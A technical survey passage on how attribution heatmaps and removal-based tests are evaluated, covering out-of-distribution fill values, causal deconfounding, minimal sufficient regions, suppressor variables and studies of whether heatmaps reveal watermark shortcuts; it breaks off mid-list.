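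Keeping only part of an input and deleting that part can favor different explanations. Suppose a model's score for "dog" is 0.6 if the photo shows a head or a body, plus 0.4 if it has a watermark. A photo with a head, a body and a watermark gets a score of 1. Keeping only the head gives 0.6 and keeping only the watermark gives 0.4, so the head looks like the better explanation. But deleting the head leaves the score at 1, because the body is still there, while deleting the watermark lowers it to 0.6, so by this test the watermark looks better. Shanklin and colleagues prove that such reversals can occur between any two of sufficiency (the keeping test), comprehensiveness (the deleting test) and infidelity, which checks how well attribution scores predict changes in the output. They argue that the measures test different claims about the model, so the choice should depend on what the explanation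 is for.

*SUNY* (Xuan, Deng and colleagues, 2023) avoids the choice by producing two heatmaps per image, one for necessity and one for sufficiency. For a photo of a dog sled, the heatmaps marked the sled as necessary and the dog as sufficient.

### Why the altered input is out of distribution

Deleting pixels from an image means replacing them with something else, such as black, the average color or random noise, and the result is an out-of-distribution input. Training did not determine how the network should classify, for example, a dog's head on a black background. Marginal Shapley values face the same objection, because they rely on impossible inputs. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) calls the resulting distortion "missingness bias" and describes how it can make a model misclassify an input that still contains the relevant features. So when the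 score drops after a deletion, the network may have relied on the deleted pixels, or it may only be responding to how unusual the altered image is.

*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) tested over 15 attribution methods on a ResNet50, a widely used image network. Changing only the fill, the values that replace deleted pixels, greatly changed how the deletion test ranked the methods. A linear model f(x) = Σ wᵢxᵢ shows why. Setting pixel i to zero changes the score by wᵢxᵢ, so the best heatmap for this test ranks pixels by weight times brightness. Adding random noise to the pixel changes the score by wᵢ times the noise, so the best heatmap ranks pixels by weight alone.

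Insertion rankings were more stable, but largely because about 80% of the insertion score came from steps at which the image was still far out of distribution. Picard and colleagues think the test mainly rewards heatmaps that quickly bring the image back into distribution. An ideal fill would remove information while keeping the image in distribution, but none of the existing fills they tested did both. With most of them, the network assigned a class with high confidence even to an image made entirely of fill. They propose using as fill an image optimized so that the activations in the network's second-to-last layer are close to zero, which improves the trade-off but doesn't eliminate it.

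*How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) lists several earlier fixes. ROAR retrains the model on inputs with the pixels removed, so that such inputs are no longer unfamiliar. But this tests a new model, which may have learned to use patterns the original did not use. ROAD addresses the shape of the deleted area, which can itself reveal the class, as when a blacked-out area in a photo is still recognizable as a dog from its outline.

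### A causal graph for the removal test

In *Deconfounding to Explanation Evaluation in Graph Neural Networks*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2022) use an SCM to describe the problem. The paper is separate from their work on invariant rationales, but one of its datasets uses the same house, cycle and crane motifs. In this dataset, the motifs are always attached to a random tree.

A trained classifier correctly labeled one such input "house". Given only the house motif, it assigned "house" a probability of 0.21. It assigned 0.70 when given a different subgraph with less information about the label. Across the dataset, the average score was 0.96 for full inputs and 0.44 for the motif alone.

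Their causal graph for the test is

G → Gₛ ← D, and Gₛ → Ŷ ← D,

where G is the full input, Gₛ the subgraph under test, Ŷ the prediction and D the "distribution shift" between full inputs and subgraphs. D opens the back-door path Gₛ ← D → Ŷ. Adjusting for D would block it, but Wu and colleagues consider D unmeasurable. They use the front-door formula instead, which needs a mediator. Theirs is a surrogate H, a complete input that contains the subgraph and resembles the training data:

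Gₛ → H → Ŷ

They assume that the subgraph affects the prediction only through the surrogate, and that D does not affect the surrogate because surrogates follow the normal data distribution. H then plays the role that tar played in the smoking example. For a subgraph g, the derivation is

P(Ŷ | do(Gₛ = g))

= Σ_h P(Ŷ | do(H = h)) P(h | do(Gₛ = g))

= Σ_h Σ_g′ P(Ŷ | h, g′) P(g′) P(h | do(Gₛ = g))

= Σ_h Σ_g′ P(Ŷ | h, g′) P(g′) P(h | g).

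The first step splits the subgraph's effect on the prediction into the subgraph's effect on the surrogate and the surrogate's effect on the prediction. The next step computes the surrogate's effect by back-door adjustment for the subgraph, which blocks the path H ← Gₛ ← D → Ŷ. In this adjustment, g′ runs over all possible subgraphs, not just the one under test. The last step drops the remaining do-operator because no back-door path from Gₛ to H is open.

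A generator supplies the surrogates. Its encoder represents each node by a few random numbers whose mean and spread depend on the full input and the subgraph. Its decoder uses these numbers to compute the probability of an edge between each pair of nodes. During training, the generator learns to restore deleted edges and to give inputs of the same class similar representations. A second network learns to distinguish generated inputs from real ones, and the generator learns to produce inputs that this network classifies as real.

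In one example, the input was a negative movie review, represented as a network of words. The explanation consisted of words such as "weak" and the link between "n't" and "funny". The explanation scored 0.385 on its own but 0.913 with 50 surrogates.

### How well the surrogates worked

Wu and colleagues ranked six explanation tools by the scores of their subgraphs, with and without surrogates, and compared these rankings with a reference ranking. The table shows the rank correlations.

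| Dataset | Basis of the reference ranking | Subgraph alone | With surrogates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Motifs on trees | Overlap with the motif | 0.011 | 0.943 |
| Handwritten digits | Overlap with the digit | −0.142 | 0.943 |
| Movie reviews | Choices of 70 volunteers | 0.657 | 0.714 |

With six tools, 0.943 means the two rankings differ only in the order of two adjacent tools. The improvement on movie reviews is so small that moving a couple of tools by one place could produce or erase it.

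The scores behind the other two figures are less impressive than the figures themselves. With surrogates, the six tools scored between 10.8% and 12.3% on the digits, where guessing would give about 10%, so the near-perfect ranking depends on very small differences. Scores for single explanations also remained a poor guide to their overlap with the reference. In the case Wu and colleagues single out as most notable, the correlation rose from −0.11 to 0.17. Surrogates raised the average score of the true motif from 0.44 to 0.60, still far below the 0.96 for full inputs.

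### Is the distribution shift a confounder?

A trained network's output depends only on the input it receives. Given the bare motif g, it outputs f(g), regardless of how the motif was chosen or what the training data looked like. P(Ŷ | do(Gₛ = g)) and P(Ŷ | Gₛ = g) are therefore equal, so there is no confounding to remove. The 0.21 is the correct effect of giving this network a bare house.

In an appendix, Wu and colleagues explain that D combines the training data, the network's weights and the explanation method. The weights influence both the subgraph that a tool selects and the prediction, so they would be a common cause in a study of many networks. But this kind of evaluation concerns one network with fixed, known weights, and a constant cannot create a correlation. "Distribution shift" is in effect a name for the missing part of the input. The bare-motif test shows only what the network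 does with a house alone, but we wanted to know what it would do if the house stayed and the rest of the graph varied.

The same fact simplifies the front-door formula. The network sees only the surrogate h, so P(Ŷ | h, g′) is f(h) for every g′. The probabilities P(g′) add up to 1, and the inner sum disappears:

Σ_h f(h) P(h | g)

This is the average output over plausible ways to fill in the rest. FIDO, an earlier method for images, used the same average. Wu and colleagues call it biased because it lacks the adjustment for g′, but for a fixed network the formulas with and without the adjustment agree. The adjustment may even make the estimate worse in practice. A surrogate always contains the subgraph that it completes, so most pairs of h and g′ never occur. A sum over only the pairs that do occur would multiply f(h) by the total probability of the subgraphs contained in h, which does not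 depend on the network.

Averaging over fill-ins is still sensible because it gives the network familiar kinds of input. But the fill-ins follow the correlations in the data, as conditional Shapley values do. In the two-source example, f₁ uses only the animal's shape, yet an explanation that highlights only the watermark would score 0.8 for it, because a generator that has learned the data well usually adds a dog to an image with a watermark. The "deconfounded" test thus brings back the influence of the website, which is the actual confounder here.

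The generator also does not match the causal graph. In the graph, the surrogate's only parent is the subgraph, but the encoder also receives the full input. If it receives the full input during evaluation, information from the deleted part can reach the surrogate, and the evaluation then attributes the effect of that information to the subgraph.

The rank correlations cannot resolve these doubts, because they use the task rationale as their reference. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the motif might not match the network's decision process exactly. *Graph Neural Network Causal Explanation via Neural Causal Models* (Behnam and Wang, 2024) describes one way this can happen, in which the network takes the shortcut of recognizing the base instead of the house. The network could not take this shortcut in Wu and colleagues' artificial data, where every base is a tree. But it could still have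 relied on one part of the house, or on the way the house joins the tree, in which case the subgraph that scored 0.70 may have been the more faithful explanation. For the movie reviews, the researchers told volunteers to look for the rational cause of a sentence's sentiment, so comparing an explanation with that reference measures how plausible people find it.

### Explanations as actual causes

A different approach starts from the theory of actual causation, which deals with the causes of particular events, such as whose match burned down a particular forest, rather than whether matches cause fires in general. *Explaining Image Classifiers* (Chockler and Halpern, 2024) applies this theory to predictions. It defines a context as one setting of the background variables, which for a classifier amounts to one image. An event is an actual cause of an outcome if both occurred, if some change to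 the event would have prevented the outcome, and if no smaller part of the event meets these conditions. The definition allows other variables to be held at their actual values while the event changes.

Suppose two arsonists each drop a match in a forest, and one match is enough to burn it. The two matches together are an actual cause of the fire, but neither match is an actual cause on its own, because the other would still have burned the forest.

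A sufficient cause has to meet four conditions:

1. The cause and the outcome both occurred.
2. Some part of the cause belongs to an actual cause of the outcome.
3. Setting the cause produces the outcome in every context.
4. No smaller part of the cause meets the first three conditions.

The third condition makes a difference if we add a context in which nobody drops a match and the forest is damper, so it needs two matches to burn. Setting one match to "dropped" would not burn the forest there, but setting both would, so only the pair is a sufficient cause.

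If the third condition applied to all possible images, the highlighted pixels would have to produce the class whatever the rest of the picture showed, which is a lot to require of a small region. Chockler and Halpern therefore restrict the contexts, for example to the original photo and partly covered versions of it, or require the conditions to hold only with high probability.

### The smallest region that is enough

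*Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) uses only one context, the fully masked image. A set of pixels is an explanation if restoring it to the masked image brings back the original class and no smaller part of the set does.

They prove that this matches the definition of an actual cause, provided that the fully masked image has a different class. However, masking these pixels is an actual cause of the blank image *not* being classified as, say, a dog, which is a different event from the original prediction. In the earlier example of a model that answers "dog" for a head or a body, the head is a minimal sufficient region, although covering it in the original photo doesn't change the answer. A minimal sufficient region can therefore miss part of what the model relies on, and it depends on the mask used.

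Finding such regions exactly is intractable for images of normal size. Chockler and colleagues' tool, ReX, approximates them:

1. It divides the image at random into four rectangles and runs the network on the combinations, with the other rectangles masked.
2. It estimates each rectangle's responsibility, which is 1 divided by the size of the smallest sufficient combination containing it. A rectangle that is enough by itself gets 1, and one that needs a partner gets ½.
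3. It divides the responsible rectangles again, keeping any partner visible, and stops when they have fewer than 10 pixels or all four parts have equal responsibility.
4. It repeats this for 20 random starting divisions and averages the results into a map.
5. It restores pixels to a masked image in order of responsibility until the original class returns.

The last step never takes a pixel away again, so the final region is sufficient but may be larger than necessary.

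The researchers also applied this last step to other tools' heatmaps to compare them with ReX. The table shows the average size of the region, as a share of the image, for ImageNet photos. Grad-CAM uses gradients at a late layer of the network, and RISE averages over random masks.

| Network | ReX | Grad-CAM | LIME | RISE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet50 | 3.3% | 4.9% | 6.5% | 10.3% |
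| Vision transformer | 16.9% | 62.8% | 22.5% | 33.6% |
| ConvNeXt | 2.9% | 3.4% | 4.9% | 6.2% |

ReX should do best on size, since that is the measure closest to what it is designed to minimize. Results on other measures were more mixed. ReX had the best insertion scores for ResNet50, but LIME had better ones for the vision transformer. On deletion, ReX did much worse than some gradient-based methods, with an area of 0.34 for ResNet50 on ImageNet compared with 0.10 for GradientSHAP.

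Chockler and colleagues reply that deletion is a poor measure. In one of their photos, a starfish has four separate regions that are each sufficient for the classification, and the class score stays high until most of them are removed. Their objection seems right for images with such redundancy, but it does not show that ReX's maps are better than maps with lower deletion scores.

They also measured the share of each region that lies inside a human-drawn outline of the object. For ResNet50, this share was 64% for ReX and 32% for Grad-CAM on one image set, and 62% for ReX and 67% for Grad-CAM on another. Like overlap with annotators' words, it measures agreement with the task rationale.

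### Are regions causally independent?

ReX assumes that regions are causally independent, meaning that setting some of them does not change the others. This simplifies the theory, because Chockler and Halpern prove that if the pixels are independent and some change to them would alter the class, the second condition for a sufficient cause follows from the other three.

The method assumes that changing one pixel does not change the others, and Chockler and colleagues argue that this is accurate for images. Painting over one corner of a photo does not alter the rest, and placing a real object in front of the subject leaves the unobscured pixels unchanged. Neighboring pixels are strongly correlated, but this is because they show the same scene. Chockler and colleagues make an exception for models that are claimed to learn causes, such as those that first predict named concepts and then derive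 the class from them.

Chockler and Halpern wrote that there may well be causal connections between pixels, and that no current approach seemed to deal with them. In their example, two pixels both have power, but the first, when on, switches the second off. The image counts as "active" if either pixel is on. Turning off the first pixel lets the second light up, so the image stays active and the first pixel seems not to matter. The definition of an actual cause correctly identifies the first pixel as a cause because it lets us hold the second at its actual value, off, while changing the first.

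As in the dispute over Shapley values, the disagreement largely disappears once we specify what the intervention changes. A program can set each pixel in a finished file separately, whereas removing the dog from the scene also removes its shadow. A test of the model rationale changes the file, so it is reasonable to assume that the pixels are independent. But this independence guarantees only that masking a region changes no other region, not that the network treats the masked region as missing.

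### Switching off parts of the network

The value used to fill in removed pixels can determine which region is found sufficient for the classification. *Activation-Deactivation* (Chanchal, Kelly and Chockler, 2025) includes an example with a photo of an ibex. Four different fill values each produced a region that the network classified as "ibex", and none of the four regions overlapped the animal.

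Their alternative, an algorithm called ConvAD, leaves the image unchanged and blocks the masked region inside the network. In a convolutional network, each value in a layer depends on a small window of the layer before. ConvAD passes a mask through the network alongside the image and computes how much of each window is visible. If the visible share is at or below a threshold, it sets the value computed from that window to zero before the next convolution. The experiments used a threshold of 0, so ConvAD zeroes only values whose whole window is masked. When nothing is masked, the altered network provably gives the same outputs as the original.

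Chanchal and colleagues tested this on three networks, using 150 photos from each of three image sets. They pasted each sufficient region onto 100 other backgrounds and counted how often the predicted class stayed the same. They report that ConvAD's regions were 30–40% more robust on average than those of other methods, and transferred up to 22% better to other networks. Most of this success was on plain backgrounds. On photos of other classes, the predicted class stayed the same in only about 20% of pastes, even for regions that retained over 90% of the network's original confidence.

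Part of ConvAD's advantage may come from the size of its regions. With ReX as the search method and no confidence requirement, they covered 16.3% of the average ImageNet photo for one network, compared with 9.3% to 10.3% for the four fill values. For another network, they covered 7.7%, compared with 1.8% to 3.7%. A larger piece of a photo should keep its class more easily on a new background. Chanchal and colleagues make this point about a rival method whose very large regions transferred well.

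It is also unclear how far the method solves the original problem. A block of zeros in a middle layer may differ as much from the later layers' training inputs as a black patch does from the first layer's, and pasting regions onto backgrounds does not test this. Near the edge of the mask, windows contain both visible and hidden pixels, so some hidden content leaks through, especially when the mask is scattered. The intervention has also changed, because the test now runs an altered network on the original image. One version of SUNY, by Xuan and colleagues, goes further and sets the weights of whole filters to zero, which removes a pattern detector everywhere in the image.

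ConvAD requires access to the network's internals and works only for convolutional networks. Chanchal and colleagues plan to extend it to transformers. Picard and colleagues note that removal is somewhat better defined for transformers because they already process an image as separate patches.

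## Whether attribution maps reveal reliance on a confounded pattern

A classifier has learned a watermark as a shortcut only if the watermark affects the prediction and is correlated with the label. A heatmap can highlight a pattern that fails either condition. Even when the attribution method works as intended, the highlighted pattern can be uncorrelated with the label.

### Features that help without being informative

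Suppose the label s is +1 or −1. One sensor measures x₁ = s + d, where the disturbance d is also +1 or −1, decided by an independent coin flip. A second sensor measures only the disturbance, so x₂ = d. A model that computes x₁ − x₂ recovers s exactly. It gives both inputs weights of the same size, even though x₂ is independent of the label.

This makes x₂ a suppressor. Without it, a model could be right at most 75% of the time, because x₁ is 0 in half of all cases and the model would then have to guess. Adding x₂ helps because x₁ is a collider, s → x₁ ← d. Once we know that x₁ is 0, we can infer from d = −1 that s = 1.

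Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) give a medical example in *Explainable AI needs formalization*. A disease may be related to blood pressure but not to age. Since normal blood pressure depends on age, a model may need a patient's age to determine whether a reading is high. In photos, lighting and weather can be suppressors. A translucent watermark over part of an animal can also be one, because a network may have to subtract it to recognize the animal.

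A suppressor can have the largest weight in a model. In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) study a version in which both inputs contain noise, with standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ and correlation c. The best linear model gives the suppressor x₂ a weight of −cσ₁/σ₂ times the weight of the informative feature x₁. If c is 0.8 and σ₁ is three times σ₂, the suppressor's weight is 2.4 times as large in magnitude as the informative feature's.

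### How attribution methods score a suppressor

Wilming and colleagues derive the scores that common methods produce in their setting. The table shows the same ideas applied to the two sensors. The first four rows are for an input with s = 1 and d = −1, so x₁ = 0, x₂ = −1 and the output is 1. The last three rows describe the whole dataset.

| Method | x₁ | x₂ (suppressor) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | 1 | −1 |
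| Marginal Shapley values | 0 | 1 |
| Conditional Shapley values | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Smallest change that reaches the decision boundary | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Permutation importance (rise in squared error when a feature is shuffled) | 4 | 2 |
| Pattern (covariance of the feature with the output) | 1 | 0 |
| FIRM (spread of the average output across the feature's values) | 0.71 | 0 |

For this input, marginal Shapley values assign all of the attribution to the suppressor, x₂. Pattern and FIRM assign it none because they relate each feature to the output separately, and the output, which equals s, is independent of x₂.

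Wilming and colleagues argue that zero is the right score because a feature can be important only if it is statistically associated with the label. Haufe and colleagues call this the statistical association property and defend it by considering how people use attributions. A doctor may compare the highlighted features with medical knowledge, a scientist may treat them as candidates for new discoveries, and a hospital may look among them for something to treat. All three assume that a highlighted feature is related to the disease. If the model uses age only to interpret blood pressure, the doctor may wrongly reject a good model, and the scientist may pursue a link between age and the disease that does not exist.

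### Should a faithful map mark the suppressor?

One can reply that a map of the model's rationale should mark x₂, because the model uses it. Changing x₂ in the model's input changes the output as much as the same change to x₁ would. If a map gave x₂ a score of zero, a developer might remove the second sensor as useless, and accuracy would fall from 100% to 75%.

Haufe and colleagues accept that most attribution methods are meant to find the features a model uses, and that a developer who wants to remove unused features needs exactly this information. But they object that it doesn't explain why the model uses a feature. A hiring model with a nonzero weight on gender might be exploiting gender, or removing the influence of gender from another input.

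They also question what "using" a feature means, since the output in an example like this one is independent of x₂. Distinguishing the world from the program resolves this question. Changing the disturbance alters both sensor readings, and their effects on the output cancel, whereas changing the x₂ field alone alters the output. The model rationale concerns the second kind of change, so on this definition the suppressor belongs on the map.

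The association condition is about the label, so it describes the task, and does so incompletely. A confounded watermark meets the condition because it is correlated with the label. In the XOR example, neither coin flip meets it, although the two together determine the label. Wilming and colleagues study only a linear problem and leave such interactions to future work.

For finding shortcuts, it helps to ask separately whether the model uses a feature and whether the feature is associated with the label. Clark and colleagues point out that combining a model of all the features with statistical tests of single features can distinguish four cases:

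| | Associated with the label | Not associated with the label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model uses it | animal's shape, or a watermark used as a shortcut | suppressor |
| Model does not use it | watermark that the model ignores | irrelevant noise |

Telling the shape from the shortcut in the first cell still requires knowledge of how the data came about.

Deletion tests cannot distinguish between the two cells in the top row. Removing x₂ makes the model worse, so a map scores better on these tests if it marks x₂. This is a flaw only if the test is supposed to identify features associated with the label, though Haufe and colleagues regard it as one.

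### Planted artifacts and users who do not know about them

An auditor often doesn't know which shortcut to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this situation in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* by planting a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background in hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog photos. Each artifact appeared in only one class, such as X-rays of children before puberty.

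To check whether a network had learned the shortcut, the researchers added the artifact to images that the network had assigned to other classes. If more than 85% of the predictions switched to the artifact's class, they called the network a spurious model. If, for every artifact and class, fewer than 10% switched, they called it a normal model. This directly measures the effect of do(artifact), so they knew which networks relied on the artifact when they tested the explanations.

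They compared heatmaps by structural similarity, a measure on which they consider 0.2 to 0.4 weak and anything above 0.75 high. These are the averages for the tag on hand X-rays:

| Maps compared | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spurious model on tagged images, and an ideal map showing only the tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
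| Normal model on tagged images, and the same ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Spurious and normal model, both on untagged images | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of an image, and guided backpropagation discards negative values as gradients pass back through the network. The maps mark the tag when the model relies on it (first row), but they mark it almost as strongly when the model ignores it (second row). For dog photos, the gradient maps of normal models were even closer to the ideal map than those of spurious models (0.76 against 0.71).

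The third row represents a user who has no tagged images and does not know the tag exists. A high value means the maps give no warning. Three of the four values are low, so the maps differ, but nothing in an untagged image would direct the user's attention to a tag. The maps of two normal models might also differ this much. With the blurred background, all four methods performed poorly even when the artifact was known.

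The other two kinds of explanation also depended on knowing what to look for. TCAV, the concept score described earlier, revealed the tag and the stripes, but not the blur, when the researchers tested them as concepts. When they tested only medical concepts, the scores of spurious and normal models were statistically indistinguishable. Influence functions rank training images by their effect on a prediction. For spurious models, more of the top-ranked images contained the artifact, but a user has to start from a suitable image and recognize what the results have in common.

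Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half of the participants had trained a machine learning model, and some were warned about possible artifacts. The table shows the median ratings.

| Explanation shown | Normal model, no warning | Spurious model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, warning |
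| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only the TCAV users who had received a warning rejected the spurious model. Without a warning, heatmaps and TCAV lowered its rating from 4 to 3, but this was not enough for users to reject it.

### Information that people cannot see

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, by Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), came to a milder conclusion. They criticized the similarity measure because it barely distinguishes good maps from useless ones. In their test with a known artifact, ideal maps scored 1.0 and maps of random noise scored 0.965.

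They replaced the human user with a classifier. For each artifact, they used computer-generated images of simple shapes to train 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that did not. The classifier received one explanation at a time and decided which kind of network had produced it. It learned from the explanations of 70 networks of each kind, and its score was its accuracy on explanations from the remaining 60 networks, where guessing would give 0.5.

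In theory, the loss of a perfect classifier would be 1 − D bits, where D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the distributions of explanations from the two kinds of network. D is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. The trained classifiers were rarely good enough for this relation to hold, so Cardozo and colleagues report accuracy. The ranges below cover three artifacts: a square, a stripe and random noise.

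| Explanation | dSprites (flat shapes) | 3dshapes (scenes with solid objects) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Integrated gradients | 0.72–0.83 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Influential training images | 0.80–0.89 | 0.68–0.87 |
| Concepts | 0.71–0.74 | 0.57–0.72 |

On 3dshapes, the classifier could tell with at least 98% accuracy from a heatmap whether the model relied on the shortcut, even when the image lacked the artifact and came from a class unrelated to it. A person looking at these heatmaps would see nothing unusual.

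The two papers are compatible because Adebayo and colleagues asked whether people notice a shortcut, while Cardozo and colleagues asked whether the explanations contain any trace of it. The classifier used by Cardozo and colleagues also learned from 140 networks labeled by whether they relied on the artifact, and an auditor has no such labels for an unknown artifact. Anyone able to produce such networks already knows the artifact and could add it to some images to test for reliance.

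### The watermark study

Clark and colleagues tested the best-known success of heatmaps, the discovery that a horse classifier relied on a photographer's watermark. They asked whether a heatmap would highlight a watermark less if the network had not learned to use it.

The experiment used 4,800 photos of cats and 4,800 of dogs in three versions of a dataset. In the confounded version, 80% of dogs and 20% of cats have a translucent watermark. In the balanced version, half of each class has it, so it is uninformative about the class but could act as a suppressor. The third version has no watermarks. Small convolutional networks were trained on each version, using five random splits of the data and five random starting points per split.

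The table shows the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a network gives a random dog photo a higher score for "dog" than it gives a random cat photo.

| Trained on | Tested on confounded photos | Tested on balanced photos | Tested without watermarks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Confounded photos | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Balanced photos | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| No watermarks | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

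The drop from 0.92 to 0.79 confirms that networks trained on confounded photos relied on the watermark.

The researchers then ran every network on each test photo with and without a watermark and computed five kinds of attribution map with default settings. Two were deconvolution, which traces a class score back through the layers, and integrated gradients. A third, Gradient SHAP, uses gradients to approximate Shapley values. The other two were variants of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides the score among the neurons of each earlier layer until it reaches the pixels. For comparison, the researchers applied a simple edge-detection filter, which uses no network.

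Their measure is the relative importance of the watermarked area:

RIW = (average |a| over the watermark's pixels) / (average |a| over all pixels),

where a is a pixel's attribution score. A value of 2 means that pixels in this area get twice the average importance. These are the averages for cat photos with a watermark:

| Method | Confounded training | Balanced training | Training without watermarks |
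| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deconvolution | 1.38 | 1.36 | 1.82 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.89 | 1.72 | 2.44 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.87 | 1.70 | 2.38 |
| LRP-ε | 1.97 | 1.76 | 2.32 |
| LRP-αβ | 2.11 | 1.77 | 3.18 |
| Edge filter | 1.79 | 1.79 | 1.79 |

Without a watermark in the photo, most values were close to 1. All five methods therefore highlight the watermark for every network, most strongly for those trained without watermarks. Across all three types of training, the presence of a watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variance in RIW. Whether training was confounded or balanced explained at most 3%. When all three types were compared, the type of training explained 8% to 31%, mainly because the networks trained without watermarks had high values.

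The first column should have stood out if the maps showed what the networks had learned about the label. Clark and colleagues conclude that the maps mainly reflect salient (bright or high-contrast) structures in the test photo.

A second experiment, on 30,000 photos of animals and vehicles, supports this. In its confounded version, half of the animal photos were darker than normal and half of the vehicle photos were brighter. The AUROC of networks trained on this version fell from 0.97 to 0.64 on balanced photos. Dark and bright photos were equally informative, yet all methods except Deconvolution gave the lightness values more importance in bright photos and less in dark ones, whatever the network had learned.

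### What the maps and the measure leave out

The study shows that a highlighted watermark is poor evidence of a shortcut, because the map looks much the same when there is no shortcut. The study does not fully establish that the maps are unrelated to what the networks do.

One reason is that Clark and colleagues compare the maps with how each network was trained, not with how much the watermark changed its output. Networks trained without watermarks did react to them. Their AUROC fell from 0.90 on clean photos to 0.87 on balanced ones and 0.85 on confounded ones, which suggests that the watermark pushed their scores toward "cat". A faithful map of these networks should therefore highlight the watermark to some extent. The networks trained on balanced data are a better test, because their AUROC was 0.89 on all three test sets and the watermark apparently had little effect on their scores.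 Their maps still gave it 1.2 to 1.8 times the average importance.

Even this may be partly due to the absolute values in the measure. In the two-sensor example with s = 1, the contributions of x₁ and x₂ to the output are 1 and 0 when there is no disturbance, and 2 and −1 when d = 1. The signed total is 1 in both cases, but the total of the absolute values rises from 1 to 3. A network that subtracts a watermark could likewise have large positive and negative scores that cancel out in the watermarked area, and a measure based on absolute values would count these as high importance.

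The sign of a score can also be informative. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, show LRP maps for a network that distinguishes smiling from unsmiling faces. The training photos had a watermark that was usually bolder on smiling faces. In the maps, a bold watermark counts toward "smiling" and against "not smiling". Averaging signed scores over many photos might therefore separate a shortcut, which always shifts the output in the same direction, from a pattern that the network only subtracts.

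The 3% figure is a share of the variance across photos with and without watermarks, most of which comes from the watermark's presence. For watermarked cat photos alone, the published means and standard errors imply that the difference between confounded and balanced training explains about 11% of the variance for integrated gradients and 19% for LRP-αβ. The distributions still overlap so much that an auditor with a single network could not tell whether its training was confounded or balanced.

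The choice of reference image also matters. Clark and colleagues repeated the experiment with inverted pixel values, so that 1 stood for black and 0 for white. The photos looked the same and the networks performed equally well, but Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε gave the watermarked area less importance when the watermark was present. Gradient SHAP used a reference of all zeros, so inverting the values changed the reference from a black image to a white one. A pale watermark differs much less from white than from black. Part of the apparent preference for bright pixels therefore comes from the default reference. Most users keep the default, so it can still mislead them.

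Clark and colleagues studied one type of small network and did not tune any method. They also did not control how informative the rest of each photo was, so the animal may sometimes have received as much importance as the watermark.

### Comparing trained networks with random ones

Adebayo and other researchers introduced a widely used check for heatmaps in 2018. It compares the heatmap for a trained network with the heatmap for one with random weights. If the two look alike, the heatmap method seems not to depend on the model. Ordinary gradients passed this check on standard image datasets, while guided backpropagation failed.

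Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the choice of task can make the maps for a random network and a trained network similar. A photo of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so a random network may respond to it, and a trained network should too. A good method would then produce similar maps for both.

They draw the comparison as a causal graph in which the task T influences both the network M and the image X, and both of these determine the map S:

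M ← T → X → S, and M → S

They treat the path through T and X as a back-door path and adjust for the task:

Λ(x) = Σ_t [ S(x; M_t) − S(x; M′) ] P(t | x),

where M_t is a network trained on task t and M′ is a random one. The effect of training on the map is thus an average over all the tasks to which image x could belong, not just the usual one.

"Confounding" may not be quite the right word for the problem, because the check uses the same image for both networks, and holding X fixed already blocks the path. The task matters because it determines what the trained network has learned, so the effect of training can be near zero for one task and large for another. Either way, a failure on one task does not show that a method ignores the model.

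The experiments show this with tasks where trained and random networks should respond to different features. In one, a network had to detect whether the bottom half of a digit was missing. On complete digits, guided backpropagation now produced clearly different maps for the trained and the random network. In another, each image combined two photos, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Maps from a network trained on this task highlighted the espresso, while maps from a random network and from a network not trained on this task highlighted both.

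These examples are also evidence that heatmaps reflect more than salience, since both objects stand out and the maps highlighted the relevant one. But Yona and Greenfeld judged the maps by eye on a small number of images. They also conclude that the check is too weak to show which methods are better, because both methods pass it on the new tasks.

### Searching many maps at once

Someone who looks at maps one by one can miss a shortcut that appears in only some of the images. Spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) computes LRP maps for many images, links each map to the most similar ones, and looks for clusters. In an example from Delzer and Bender, half of the images of the digit 0 are red and all other digits are white. The maps for 0 fall into two clusters, one for images that the network recognizes by color and one for those it recognizes by shape.

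The clusters can also be used to label which images contain the artifact, as many methods for correcting a network require. Delzer and Bender compared correction methods on small datasets with a very strong shortcut, as might occur in medicine. Methods that used explanations generally did better than the others. Counterfactual knowledge distillation was the most consistent. It adds edited images to the training data to break the link between the artifact and the class label. SpRAy worked less well when the features were complex or when very few images lacked the usual combination of artifact and class.

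These results show that explanations can help repair a network, even though a single heatmap is weak evidence of a shortcut. But the watermark study suggests that similar maps might cluster just because some images contain a conspicuous artifact. The cluster would then correctly identify those images without showing that the network relies on the artifact.

### Shortcuts in medical images

Janizek, Xu and colleagues (2026) treat explanations as a source of hypotheses and then test these by editing images. Their method, from *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, is for models that accept both images and text. It has four steps:

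1. A separate model scores how well each of tens of thousands of words describes each image.
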